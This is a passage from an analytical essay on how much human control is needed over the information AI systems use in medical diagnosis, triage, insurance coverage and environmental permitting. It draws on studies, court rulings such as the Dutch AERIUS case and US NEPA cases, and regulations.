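| Doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
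| OpenAI's o3 with a simple prompt | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 playing a panel of doctors, with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| o3 playing a panel, without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several such panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

This study is the strongest evidence against requiring a person to choose the context of each diagnosis. Nobody selected the AI's material, and it was right about four times as often as the doctors. But the doctors worked under unusual limits. They could not use search engines, language models or other online medical sources, because the answers had been published online. All of them were generalists, who would normally refer such patients to a specialist. The cases were also much harder than those in ordinary practice and included no healthy patients, so the study could not measure how often the AI would find a disease that wasn't there.

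The study also does not show how much of the AI's advantage came from asking better questions and how much from reasoning better about the answers. Researchers could separate the two by having the model and the doctors each reason from the answers the other had obtained.

The comparison between the versions of o3 is more informative about context, because the model stayed the same. One patient, in hospital for alcohol withdrawal, had drunk hand sanitiser. With the simple prompt, o3 focused on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel version asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests, and reached the right diagnosis for $795. Across all cases, the panel without a budget cost much less than the simple prompt. It was also slightly more accurate, but that difference could have been due to chance.

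Researchers designed that panel with advice from doctors. They assigned one simulated member to challenge the leading diagnosis and another to question expensive tests. The researchers controlled how the AI searched without choosing anything it found, which is a loose form of control by rule.

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AMIE system with 100 real patients at a Boston clinic, rather than with case files. Each patient typed answers to AMIE's questions up to five days before an urgent care appointment, while a doctor watched on a video call, ready to stop the conversation if it became unsafe. The doctors never had to stop one. The final diagnosis, taken from the patient's chart eight weeks later, was on AMIE's list of possible diagnoses in 90 per cent of cases and in its top three in 75 per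 cent.

Specialists who did not know which plan came from whom rated the diagnoses of AMIE and the clinic's doctors about equally, but found the doctors' treatment plans more practical and cost-effective. The doctors may have known things about the patient or the clinic that AMIE had not asked about. They had also received AMIE's transcript and its list of diagnoses before the appointment, so the study did not compare AMIE with doctors working alone. It had no control group, and it excluded mental health complaints, pregnant patients and people whose main language was not English.

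Before giving its assessment, AMIE summarises what it has understood and invites the patient to correct it. This is a useful safeguard because the patient, who doesn't choose the questions, can still fix the context before anybody relies on it. If the disability agency had shown the woman its two-page summary in the same way, she would probably have asked about her physiotherapist.

### What the doctor knows

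*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that people can bring useful context of their own. In the study, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 patients. For each reading, they received an AI's estimate of how likely each abnormality was, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The AI had been trained only on X-rays. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

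To score the readings, the researchers had five experienced chest radiologists estimate the same probabilities. They averaged the five estimates and, as their standard, counted an abnormality as present if the average was above 50 per cent. For each abnormality, the error was

|p − ω|

where p is the probability the radiologist gave and ω is 1 if the standard counted the abnormality as present and 0 if not. The clinical history reduced the average error by 4.0 per cent. That is a small gain, since the average error was only about 0.22 to begin with. The comparison also slightly favours the history, because the five experts had seen it too.

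The AI's estimates did not reduce the radiologists' average error, although the AI alone was more accurate than 78 per cent of them. The estimates helped when they put the chance of an abnormality near zero, and did harm when they fell in the middle range. Agarwal and colleagues think the radiologists made two mistakes, giving the AI's estimates too little weight and treating them as independent of their own. Suppose a radiologist starts from even odds, sees a shadow and puts the chance of disease at 80 per cent, or odds of 4 to 1. The AI's estimate is also 80 per cent. If the two estimates were independent, she should multiply the odds to get 16 to 1, or about 94 per cent. But if both are based on the same shadow, the AI's estimate adds no information and she should stay at 80 per cent.

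"Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence: Experimental Evidence from Radiology" concludes that a hospital should usually send a case either to the AI or to a radiologist, and seldom to a radiologist who has seen the AI's answer. Other research has also found that people working with an AI often do worse than the better of the two would alone. These findings are a problem for anyone who wants a person to supervise every diagnosis.

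The experiment is better evidence for including the clinical history in the context than for having humans control that context. The history helped because it contained relevant facts. Agarwal and colleagues say that logistical and privacy problems made such records hard to use for training, but a hospital could give the same facts to a newer AI that reads text.

### Triage and the patient's own words

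In triage by chat, the patient writes much of the model's context. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested how much the patient's way of writing affects the model's answers. They took about 200 health questions, some from Reddit and some paired with invented summaries of cancer patients, and changed them in nine ways that left the medical facts alone, such as adding typos or extra spaces, making the tone uncertain or dramatic, or changing the patient's gender where it was medically irrelevant. Four models answered both versions.

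Models sometimes change their advice when asked the same question twice, so the researchers counted only the changes beyond this normal variation. Advice about whether to manage at home changed about 7 percentage points more often after the rewording, and 13 points more often when the tone was dramatic. The changed advice often recommended less care. Among patients who clinicians thought needed medical attention, wrong advice to manage at home became about 4 points more common. Extra spaces led to about 7 per cent more errors for women than for men.

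The models tested are now old (GPT-4 was the strongest), and newer ones may be more consistent. AI also did some of the rewording and classified the answers. Gourabathina and colleagues found that overall accuracy on these written questions did not change, because mistakes in one direction offset mistakes in the other. A clinic that checked only average accuracy would therefore miss the patients whom the software wrongly sent home after the rewording.

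Human control over the context does not solve this problem, because a human wrote the message. The clinic could have the software ask everyone the same questions about danger signs. For back pain, these might cover numbness between the legs and loss of bladder control, which can indicate an emergency. Controlling the context by rule in this way makes the advice depend less on how well someone writes. But the software should also keep the original message, since a frightened tone sometimes reflects how ill a person is.

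The Boston study provides little evidence about triage because clinic staff ruled out emergencies before anyone spoke to AMIE. Elsewhere, people use chatbots without this screening. Brown and Yamoah (2026) report in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* that phone companies and health platforms in Ghana offer chatbots that collect symptoms and recommend whether to seek care, and that this may be the main form of triage for some people. Users may not know that the adviser is an AI, how certain it is, or how to challenge it.

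### An insurer's context

Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. His insurer, UnitedHealth, stopped paying for his rehabilitation when, according to his family, his doctors thought he still needed it. In November 2023 his estate and other patients sued the company in a federal court in Minnesota, alleging that it had used a program called nH Predict to override doctors' judgement. The program compares a patient with earlier patients to estimate how long they will need care after leaving hospital.

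The lawsuit alleged that only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appealed refusals, and that more than 90 per cent of the appealed refusals were reversed. If both figures are right, the insurer would rarely hear about a mistake, and nobody could infer the overall error rate from the appeals. UnitedHealth replied that nH Predict only helps staff and families to plan care, and that the company's doctors decide coverage using Medicare's criteria. STAT News reported in 2023 that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1 per cent of the length the program predicted. If so, staff could in theory depart from the prediction but had a strong reason not to.

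In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrode them, but allowed claims for breach of contract and bad faith to proceed. UnitedHealth had stated in its policy documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, and a court could examine whether the company had kept that promise. The judge did not decide whether the allegations were true.

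The dispute is partly about context, because a forecast based on other patients' records can't account for a man's own wound or whether he can climb his stairs unless someone has entered those facts. In February 2024, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, told private Medicare insurers that they must base decisions on the individual's circumstances. Insurers would break the rules if they used an algorithm that relied on a larger data set instead of the patient's own history, the doctor's recommendations or the clinical notes.

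California wrote a similar requirement into its law SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025. When a health insurer uses AI to judge whether treatment is medically necessary, the tool must base its determination, as applicable, on three things:

- the patient's medical history
- her individual circumstances, as the doctor requesting the treatment presents them
- other relevant information in her clinical record

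The tool may not rely solely on data about groups. It may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor or other competent professional may do that, after considering the same kinds of information. State regulators may inspect the tool.

SB 1120 comes closer than the EU's AI Act to requiring control over context. A California insurer cannot escape its duty by leaving retrieval to a vendor, whereas a European agency might. The law does not require anyone to choose the documents for each patient. It also lets the insurer decide, at least initially, what "relevant" means, and a tool that read a poor summary of the record could arguably comply. The law gives patients no right to see what the tool received. Its reach is also limited because federal law governs private Medicare plans and many employer health plans.

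In January 2026, CMS began a Medicare experiment called WISeR in six states. It pays technology companies to use AI to help review requests for certain treatments, such as implanted nerve stimulators and some knee operations. The companies receive a share of the money Medicare saves when it does not pay for care they find inappropriate, which gives them a financial interest in refusals. A licensed clinician must approve each refusal, and CMS planned to adjust the payments for the quality of the companies' work.

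Under that arrangement, a company could profit from an honest mistake. If its software missed a letter showing that a patient had already tried physiotherapy without success, the request would look premature, and the company could refuse it and count the refusal as a saving. This could happen without anyone intending it, but staff would have less reason to look for missing letters than for unnecessary operations. If the clinician who approves refusals sees only what the software found, she is in the same position as the disability official. Here, whether the party that picks the documents gains from a refusal matters more than whether that party is a human or a machine.

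### Bearing the weight of a decision

Some people would object to an AI refusing a patient treatment even if the refusal were correct. Susienka (2026) argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that a patient who is denied a life-saving treatment deserves a decision from a person who appreciates what it means for her life. The argument starts from recognition respect, the respect owed to people simply as moral agents. Doctors have particular duties to their patients, including a duty to make a judgement their own and face its consequences. Software cannot fulfil this duty, and a doctor who only passes on the software's conclusion has not fulfilled it.

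On this view, the loss remains even when the AI is accurate and unbiased and it is clear whom to blame for mistakes. The argument therefore doesn't depend on most of the evidence above. It also explains why a patient might mind hearing a correct cancer diagnosis from a chatbot, which arguments about error cannot explain.

Susienka adds that people deserve a judgement about their own case, whereas an AI reports on people who resemble them. This argument is less convincing, because a doctor who recommends chemotherapy also relies on trials in other patients, and a language model that has read someone's history can take account of details that a hurried doctor would miss.

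The argument requires a doctor to know enough about the patient to endorse the decision for that patient, but not to control the AI's context. She may learn enough by talking to the patient. She must also be free to disagree with the AI, or her endorsement means nothing. If the AI is much more accurate, that freedom leads to more mistakes. Suppose an AI misses 5 cancers in every 1,000 patients and doctors who may overrule it miss 15. Ten more patients in every 1,000 would then go undiagnosed so that a doctor could make each decision her own. Many patients would refuse that tradeoff, and it would be odd to insist on it out of respect for them.

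One possible solution is for the AI to give the diagnosis and the doctor to explain it, discuss what the patient wants and take responsibility for the treatment they choose. Durán and Jongsma describe a somewhat similar role for doctors, who deliberate about a result without having to explain the algorithm.

Such a division is impossible without a doctor. In Tanzania, health programmes use software to look for tuberculosis in chest X-rays because radiologists are scarce. Brown and Yamoah say that a patient may receive a result that no clinician has reviewed, without learning that software produced it or how often the software is wrong. They want patients to know about the AI and to be able to ask for a human decision. They rely on published studies and deployment guides because nobody has systematically studied how these patients understand such systems. Telling patients about the AI takes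 little effort. A right to a human reading would be less useful in a district with nobody to read the X-rays, and withholding the software until someone was available could leave tuberculosis untreated. Susienka accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option available, so long as people are honest about what they are giving up.

In January 2026 Utah allowed software from Doctronic to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs without a doctor approving each one. The programme excluded drugs with a high risk of abuse, and doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the software acted alone. A doctor has already chosen the drug, so a renewal usually carries little moral weight. The software works mainly from the patient's prescription history and her answers to set questions, so its context is easy to describe and check. It could still make a mistake if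 she forgot to mention a new medicine from another clinic. Requiring an up-to-date list from her pharmacies would do more to prevent this than requiring a doctor's signature.

### How much control each decision needs

| | Diagnosis and treatment | Triage | Insurance coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does law limit the material? | Hardly, since anything relevant may help | Usually only through clinical protocols | Yes, through the policy, Medicare's criteria and laws such as SB 1120 |
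| Does the decision-maker owe reasons? | Yes, so that the patient can consent | Yes, but brief ones may do | Yes, especially for a refusal |
| Do outcomes show whether the decision was right? | Often, though sometimes late | Partly, if patients come back | Rarely to the insurer, except through appeals |
| Can anyone undo a mistake? | Sometimes | Often, if someone notices quickly | The payment, but not always the missed treatment |

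Outcomes are a less reliable guide to diagnosis than the table may suggest. Agarwal and colleagues note that most chest conditions have no definitive test, and that where one exists, patients tend to get it only if a radiologist recommends it. A disease the radiologist misses may therefore remain undetected. Still, a hospital can learn more from its patients' later health than the disability agency can from its refusals, and it can test an AI before relying on it.

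For diagnosis, this favours letting the AI ask its own questions, as long as the patient can correct the AI's account and the doctor can see what it asked and add what she knows. Requiring doctors to choose the context could make diagnoses worse. Triage needs firmer rules, including fixed questions about danger signs and an easy way to reach a person. The triage service should also follow up some of the people it told to stay at home, because its records would not show whether they went to another hospital or died.

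Coverage decisions need the most control, because the organisation that assembles the context may gain from what it leaves out. Someone other than the insurer should decide which records the AI must receive. If the AI recommends a refusal, the treating doctor and the patient should see the list of records before the decision, and a clinician whose pay does not depend on the outcome should read the important ones in full. Insurers could free some of the time needed for these checks by letting software approve the clear cases, as in Buijsman's example.

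## Environmental decisions

The woman with the back injury could notice the missing letter because the file was about her. When an authority approves a pig farm or a railway, the file may concern thousands of people, several rivers and a rare species, and no single person knows everything that should be in it. An AI system could therefore leave something out without anyone knowing enough to complain.

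Two kinds of environmental work need different amounts of human control. Permits and impact assessments weigh competing interests, such as creating jobs and protecting a bog, and often no later event shows whether the authority struck the right balance. Monitoring and forecasting produce claims that people can check, such as how high a river will be on a given day. The two overlap when an authority grants permits based on a forecast, as happened in the Netherlands.

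### The Dutch nitrogen software

Nitrogen from manure and traffic settles on the ground, sometimes far from its source, and damages plants that need poor soil. By 2015, 118 of the 162 Dutch nature sites in the EU's protected network were receiving too much of it. Almost any new road, housing estate or barn added a little more, so each needed a complicated assessment, and permits stalled. The government responded with a national programme, the PAS, which was supposed to reduce nitrogen deposition and let developers' new projects add back part of the reduction.

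Authorities had to run the programme with a software package, AERIUS. A farmer entered his planned sources of nitrogen, and the Calculator module estimated how much would reach each protected site. If the estimate was below 0.05 mol per hectare per year (a mol of nitrogen weighs about 14 grams), he needed no permit. Between 0.05 and 1 mol, he usually only had to notify the authorities. Above that, he needed a permit, and any increase had to fit within the remaining allowance. The Register module tracked the allowance, and the Monitor module forecast the nitrogen on each hectare.

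The province of Noord-Brabant granted permits to six livestock farms in this way, and a conservation group that looks after the Peel bogs challenged them. Arguing about a single farm would have achieved little. According to Raad van State's *Uitspraak 201600614/1/R2* (2017), the ruling of the country's highest general administrative court, one new farm with 300 dairy cows and 320 pigs would add at most 2.99 mol per hectare to a bog. A nearby bog already received 1,300 to 1,600 mol per hectare. The permits relied on an assessment of the whole programme, so the group had to dispute the programme's forecasts.

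The group complained that outsiders could hardly see the assumptions and calculations behind those forecasts. The software was available online, with 190 factsheets about its methods and data, but the factsheets did not always explain where the numbers came from. For example, the programme relied on farm closures to reduce nitrogen emissions, and one factsheet gave the expected percentage of closures in each province. The province cited a research report as a source, but the judges could not derive the percentages from it.

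On 17 May 2017 (ECLI:NL:RVS:2017:1259), the court warned that partly automated decisions like these can be a "black box" to the people who want to challenge them. Objectors who cannot check how an authority reached its decision are at a disadvantage in court. The ministers therefore had to publish their choices, data and assumptions fully, in time and without waiting for a request, so that outsiders could assess the material or have an expert do so, and dispute it with reasons.

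The court then applied this standard. The programme forecast that average nitrogen would fall from 1,830 mol in 2012 to 1,535 in 2020. Policies already in place accounted for 245 mol of this 295 mol reduction, so the forecast depended mostly on an existing trend. Yet the concentration of ammonia in the air had not fallen since 2000, even though calculated emissions had. The province said the forecast allowed for this, but nothing in the programme's documents showed how. The government had also assumed economic growth of 2.5 per cent a year as a safety margin, but nobody could tell how big the margin was because the programme did not state the expected growth rate.

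The court thought the ministers could probably repair these faults, but it also had questions about EU nature law, which it referred to the EU's Court of Justice. In May 2019, after receiving the answers, it ruled that authorities could not use the programme to grant permits.

RIVM, the Dutch public health and environment institute, found that the AERIUS software, which it managed itself, worked correctly. Even an independent finding would not have answered the objectors, because software can calculate correctly with closure percentages that nobody can justify. Benhadi (2019), in *Geautomatiseerde besluitvorming in het omgevingsrecht*, thought that legal writers had been wrong to overlook this part of the ruling.

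### From a calculator to a language model

AERIUS is a fixed calculation rather than a language model, so the same version gives the same farm the same result every time. It is also an almost pure case of control by rule. The same rules apply to thousands of projects, so one set of publications could serve every objector.

A language model that drafts impact assessments receives a different context for each project. To meet the Dutch standard, an authority would have to publish its standing instructions and search rules once and, for each assessment, a list of what the model received. It would also have to explain its choices, such as an instruction to ignore surveys more than five years old, which could matter more than any single document. A Dutch court might not extend the ruling this far, but the concern about unequal parties would apply at least as strongly.

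The EU's AI Act adds little here because its list of high-risk uses does not include environmental permits or impact assessments. An AI safety component in a water supply could count as high-risk, but a permitting authority would normally have no duty under the Act to keep logs or arrange human oversight of its AI drafting tool.

The Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty on environmental rights, gives the public more access to information. The EU and the Netherlands are parties, but the United States is not. Anyone may ask a public authority for environmental information without giving a reason, and should normally receive it within a month. The treaty's definition of environmental information covers economic analyses and "assumptions used in environmental decision-making", which might include a system prompt that tells a model which effects to treat as significant.

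For projects such as large factories and intensive pig farms, the authority must also let people take part while all options are open and give them access to the information relevant to the decision. It must take due account of their comments and publish its reasons, and people can go to court if it does not. However, authorities may withhold unfinished material, internal communications and some trade secrets, and a vendor would probably claim that its prompt is a trade secret. The treaty does not require an authority to store what a model received, so an authority that kept no record of the context may have nothing to disclose.

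### What American courts review

In the United States, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires agencies to take a "hard look" at a proposed action and consider alternatives, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)*. If the action may significantly affect the environment, they must write an environmental impact statement. The law does not forbid harmful projects, so disputes are mostly about whether the agency considered what it should have.

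The US Secretary of Transportation approved a six-lane motorway through a park in Memphis. The law allowed this only if there was no "feasible and prudent" alternative, and he did not explain why he thought there was none. His lawyers later defended the decision with statements written for the lawsuit. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Supreme Court rejected these as after-the-fact reasons and told the lower court to examine the full record the Secretary had before him when he decided. A disability official who justified her refusal only afterwards would have much the same problem.

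In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that an agency must examine the relevant data and explain how its choice follows from them, and may not ignore an important aspect of the problem. The government had scrapped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars because it doubted that the seat belts would do much good, but it had never considered requiring airbags alone.

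In *Using AI in NEPA Review*, Saren (2025) expects AI-drafted impact statements to be vulnerable in court if they lack a traceable rationale or meaningful public input. Saren also thinks judges are becoming less willing to defer to agencies' expertise. This is true when judges interpret laws, but in May 2025 the Supreme Court moved toward more deference on impact statements.

*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (Environmental Law Reporter, 2025) summarises a case about an 88-mile railway in Utah's Uinta Basin. The agency's environmental impact statement ran to more than 3,600 pages but did not fully assess the oil drilling and refining that the railway might encourage. All eight justices who took part sided with the agency, holding that it did not have to consider separate projects at either end of the line. According to Linklaters' *SCOTUS Unanimously Limits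 Judicial Review and Narrows the Scope of NEPA*, courts must now defer to an agency's choices about scope, alternatives and detail if they fall within a "broad zone of reasonableness".

Agencies were already winning about 80 per cent of cases over full impact statements, according to IFP's *Breaking the NEPA Litigation Doom Loop*. *The Price of Speed* (Xuereb, 2026) argues that the ruling speeds up a wider retreat from environmental review. The ruling does make it harder to use the courts to find out whether an AI tool missed something.

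### AI in American permitting

In an April 2025 memorandum, the president told agencies to "make maximum use of technology in environmental review and permitting processes". Beveridge & Diamond's *Using AI in NEPA Analysis and Permitting* reports that the White House Council on Environmental Quality then released a Permitting Technology Action Plan. By October 2025 the council was about to invite proposals under the plan, and private firms were launching AI tools for public engagement, according to *With Hill Talks In Limbo, Groups Step Up Efforts To Use AI* (2025). A lawyer at Beveridge & Diamond told Law360, a legal news service, that the lack of detail about how agencies use AI in reviews had caused confusion.

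The best-known project is PermitAI, at the Energy Department's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. Its tools search more than 140,000 documents from over 50 years of reviews. The tools also process public comments and draft sections of new statements, according to the Northern Alaska Environmental Center's *AI Is Entering Federal Permitting*. The centre, an environmental group, thinks the search tools could help the public as well as the agencies.

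PNNL's *PermitAI Public-Private Partnership Speeds Environmental Review Drafting Tasks* (2026) describes a test PNNL ran with OpenAI. Nineteen experts built 102 drafting tasks from published impact statements, and AI agents wrote sections from several reference documents. The lead researcher called the results promising but said the systems "still require human oversight". The drafts can include pointers to the original documents. These pointers help an expert check a draft's claims but not find what it leaves out.

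In other tests too, a system could answer every question correctly without anyone learning that a survey was missing from the impact statement. For *Benchmarking LLMs for Environmental Review and Permitting* (2024), researchers chose ten passages from each statement and had GPT-4 write questions about them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Dense Retrievers in Interdisciplinary Domains* (2025) includes 51 to 63 questions on each of ten statements.

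People have found invented sources in official documents. iAfrica reports that a civil rights group found at least six invented sources among the 67 cited in a South African government policy, and that a US report on children's health cited studies that do not exist. *Expert’s Credibility Questioned After AI-Generated Sources Surface in Youth Climate Trial* (The Energy Mix, 2026) reports that in November 2026 one of Canada's expert witnesses in the trial said he had used ChatGPT to help compile sources and had "failed to validate one of them".

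None of these is an impact assessment, and the evidence about assessments is weaker. Parsons (2026), in *Phantom science*, describes a government report behind a major project that seemed full of citations to nonexistent papers, all supporting the developers. He does not name the report, so others cannot check it. Slides from NAEP, an association of environmental professionals, warn that agencies are receiving AI-generated reports with fabricated citations and generic text that could describe any site, but they don't name any examples either.

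Omissions from environmental impact statements are harder to spot than invented citations, and some of the people who prepare the statements benefit from leaving things out. The Interior Department lets applicants, or contractors they direct, prepare impact statements under the agency's supervision, according to JD Supra's *Environmental Groups Challenge Interior Department’s New NEPA Procedures*. A mining company could therefore choose the context for an AI that assesses the company's own mine.

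### A missing survey and a batch of letters

Suppose a company wants to build a road to a mine. A biologist has found a seasonal pond with breeding salamanders on the route, but her survey is filed as "Appendix K: hydrology notes". The agency's drafting tool searches for "wetlands" and retrieves an old map that does not show the pond, so it writes that the road crosses no wetlands. Meanwhile, 600 villagers have sent handwritten letters, which the comment software cannot read. An official reviews the draft, finds a source for every claim and approves the road.

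A local group sues. It can argue that the survey belongs in the record, even though the model never received it, because the survey was in the agency's files when the agency decided. Under *Overton Park*, the agency could not rely on a new statement from an official that the pond was too small to matter. Under *State Farm*, the group would argue that the agency ignored an important aspect of the problem. The missing survey resembles the missing objection in *Peko-Wallsend*.

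The agency would cite *Seven County*, in which the Supreme Court told judges to respect agencies' choices. If the agency's statement had described the pond in a paragraph and called it insignificant, a court would probably have deferred. But here nobody chose to ignore the pond. The agency might reply that it chose the search tool, and that its choice of method was reasonable. This would be more convincing if the agency had tested the tool on old files, or had a rule that every field survey must be included in the context.

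Even if the group wins, the road may go ahead. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* notes that a court need not always cancel an approval while the agency corrects its analysis. The Supreme Court suggested that an approval can stand despite a flawed statement unless there is reason to think the agency might have refused the project after a fuller analysis. The agency would say it would have approved the road anyway, and by then the company might have filled in the pond.

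The letters are easier to protect than the survey because the villagers know what they sent and can look for a response to it. Leaving out letters that only repeat what other people wrote is disrespectful but may not affect the result, whereas leaving out one that explains where the village gets its drinking water may affect it a great deal. The survey has no reader who would notice its omission unless the biologist happens to see the draft. An agency could solve much of this problem cheaply by sending each draft to the people who conducted the surveys in its file and asking whether it accurately represents their findings.

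Publishing the draft for comment would give everyone else the same chance. Saren describes a 45-day comment period for draft impact statements, but the federal rules have been changing quickly. In December 2025, environmental groups sued the Interior Department, accusing it of eliminating the public's role in reviews of logging, drilling and mining (Center for Biological Diversity, *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, 2025). If the accusation is right, the people most likely to notice a missing survey might not see the statement until after the approval.

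### Files too large to select by hand

Opponents of human control have a strong practical argument here. At two minutes per document, one person would need more than two years of full-time work to glance at everything in PermitAI's collection. Reviews were already slow without AI. Saren cites official figures showing that impact statements took 4.5 years on average and that a quarter took more than six. An official who had to approve each document would either further delay projects, including wind farms and railways, or approve most documents unread.

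Software may also find comments that staff would miss. Suppose an agency receives 100,000 comments, 40 of which contain new technical information. Reading every comment at a minute each would take nearly 1,700 hours. Staff who read a random 5 per cent would find about two of the 40, while software that read everything and recognised 80 per cent of the useful comments would find 32. These figures are made up, but the best model also beat the best human in the test on 800 medical abstracts.

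This is a good argument against case-by-case control, but not against rules. The eight comments the software missed might all be handwritten or in Spanish. Staff who checked a random 5 per cent of the rejected comments would miss all eight about two times in three (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66). They would do better to read every comment in a format or language that the software handles badly, and to check a sample of the rest.

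### Forecasts that people can check

For monitoring and short-term forecasts, accuracy is usually enough. If an AI system predicts a river's height every day, the agency can compare its predictions with the gauge's readings, and nobody needs to have approved the data behind each prediction. People still have to decide where to put the gauges, because a system that is accurate at every gauge can still be wrong about a valley without one.

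The argument is weaker when a forecast supports a permit. When farmers applied in 2015, nobody could check a forecast of nitrogen in 2020, yet authorities gave them allowances that, in principle, had no expiry date. The Dutch government planned to monitor the results and adjust the programme. The court accepted this as an extra safeguard, but still required authorities to be certain that the farms would not harm the sites before granting permits.

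| | Permits and impact assessments | Monitoring and forecasting |
|---|---|---|
| Does law limit the material? | It mostly sets what the authority must consider, and excludes little | Technical standards may govern measurements |
| Does the authority owe reasons? | Yes, to the applicant and the public | Usually only an account of the method, unless the result leads to a fine or a permit |
| Do outcomes show whether the decision was right? | They may show the damage, often years later, but not whether it was worth it | Usually, for short-term forecasts |
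| Can anyone undo a mistake? | Often not, once building starts | The forecast, but not the damage from a missed flood warning |

The law mainly governs what an authority must consider, so the most useful rules for permits are those that specify what must enter the AI's context. The context should include every field survey, every objection from another public body and every public comment that raises a new point. The authority, not the applicant, should write the rules and run the searches. It should publish the list of documents with the draft, while people can still add to the list. The official who signs the permit should read the main surveys herself, since she has to explain why the project is worth the damage.
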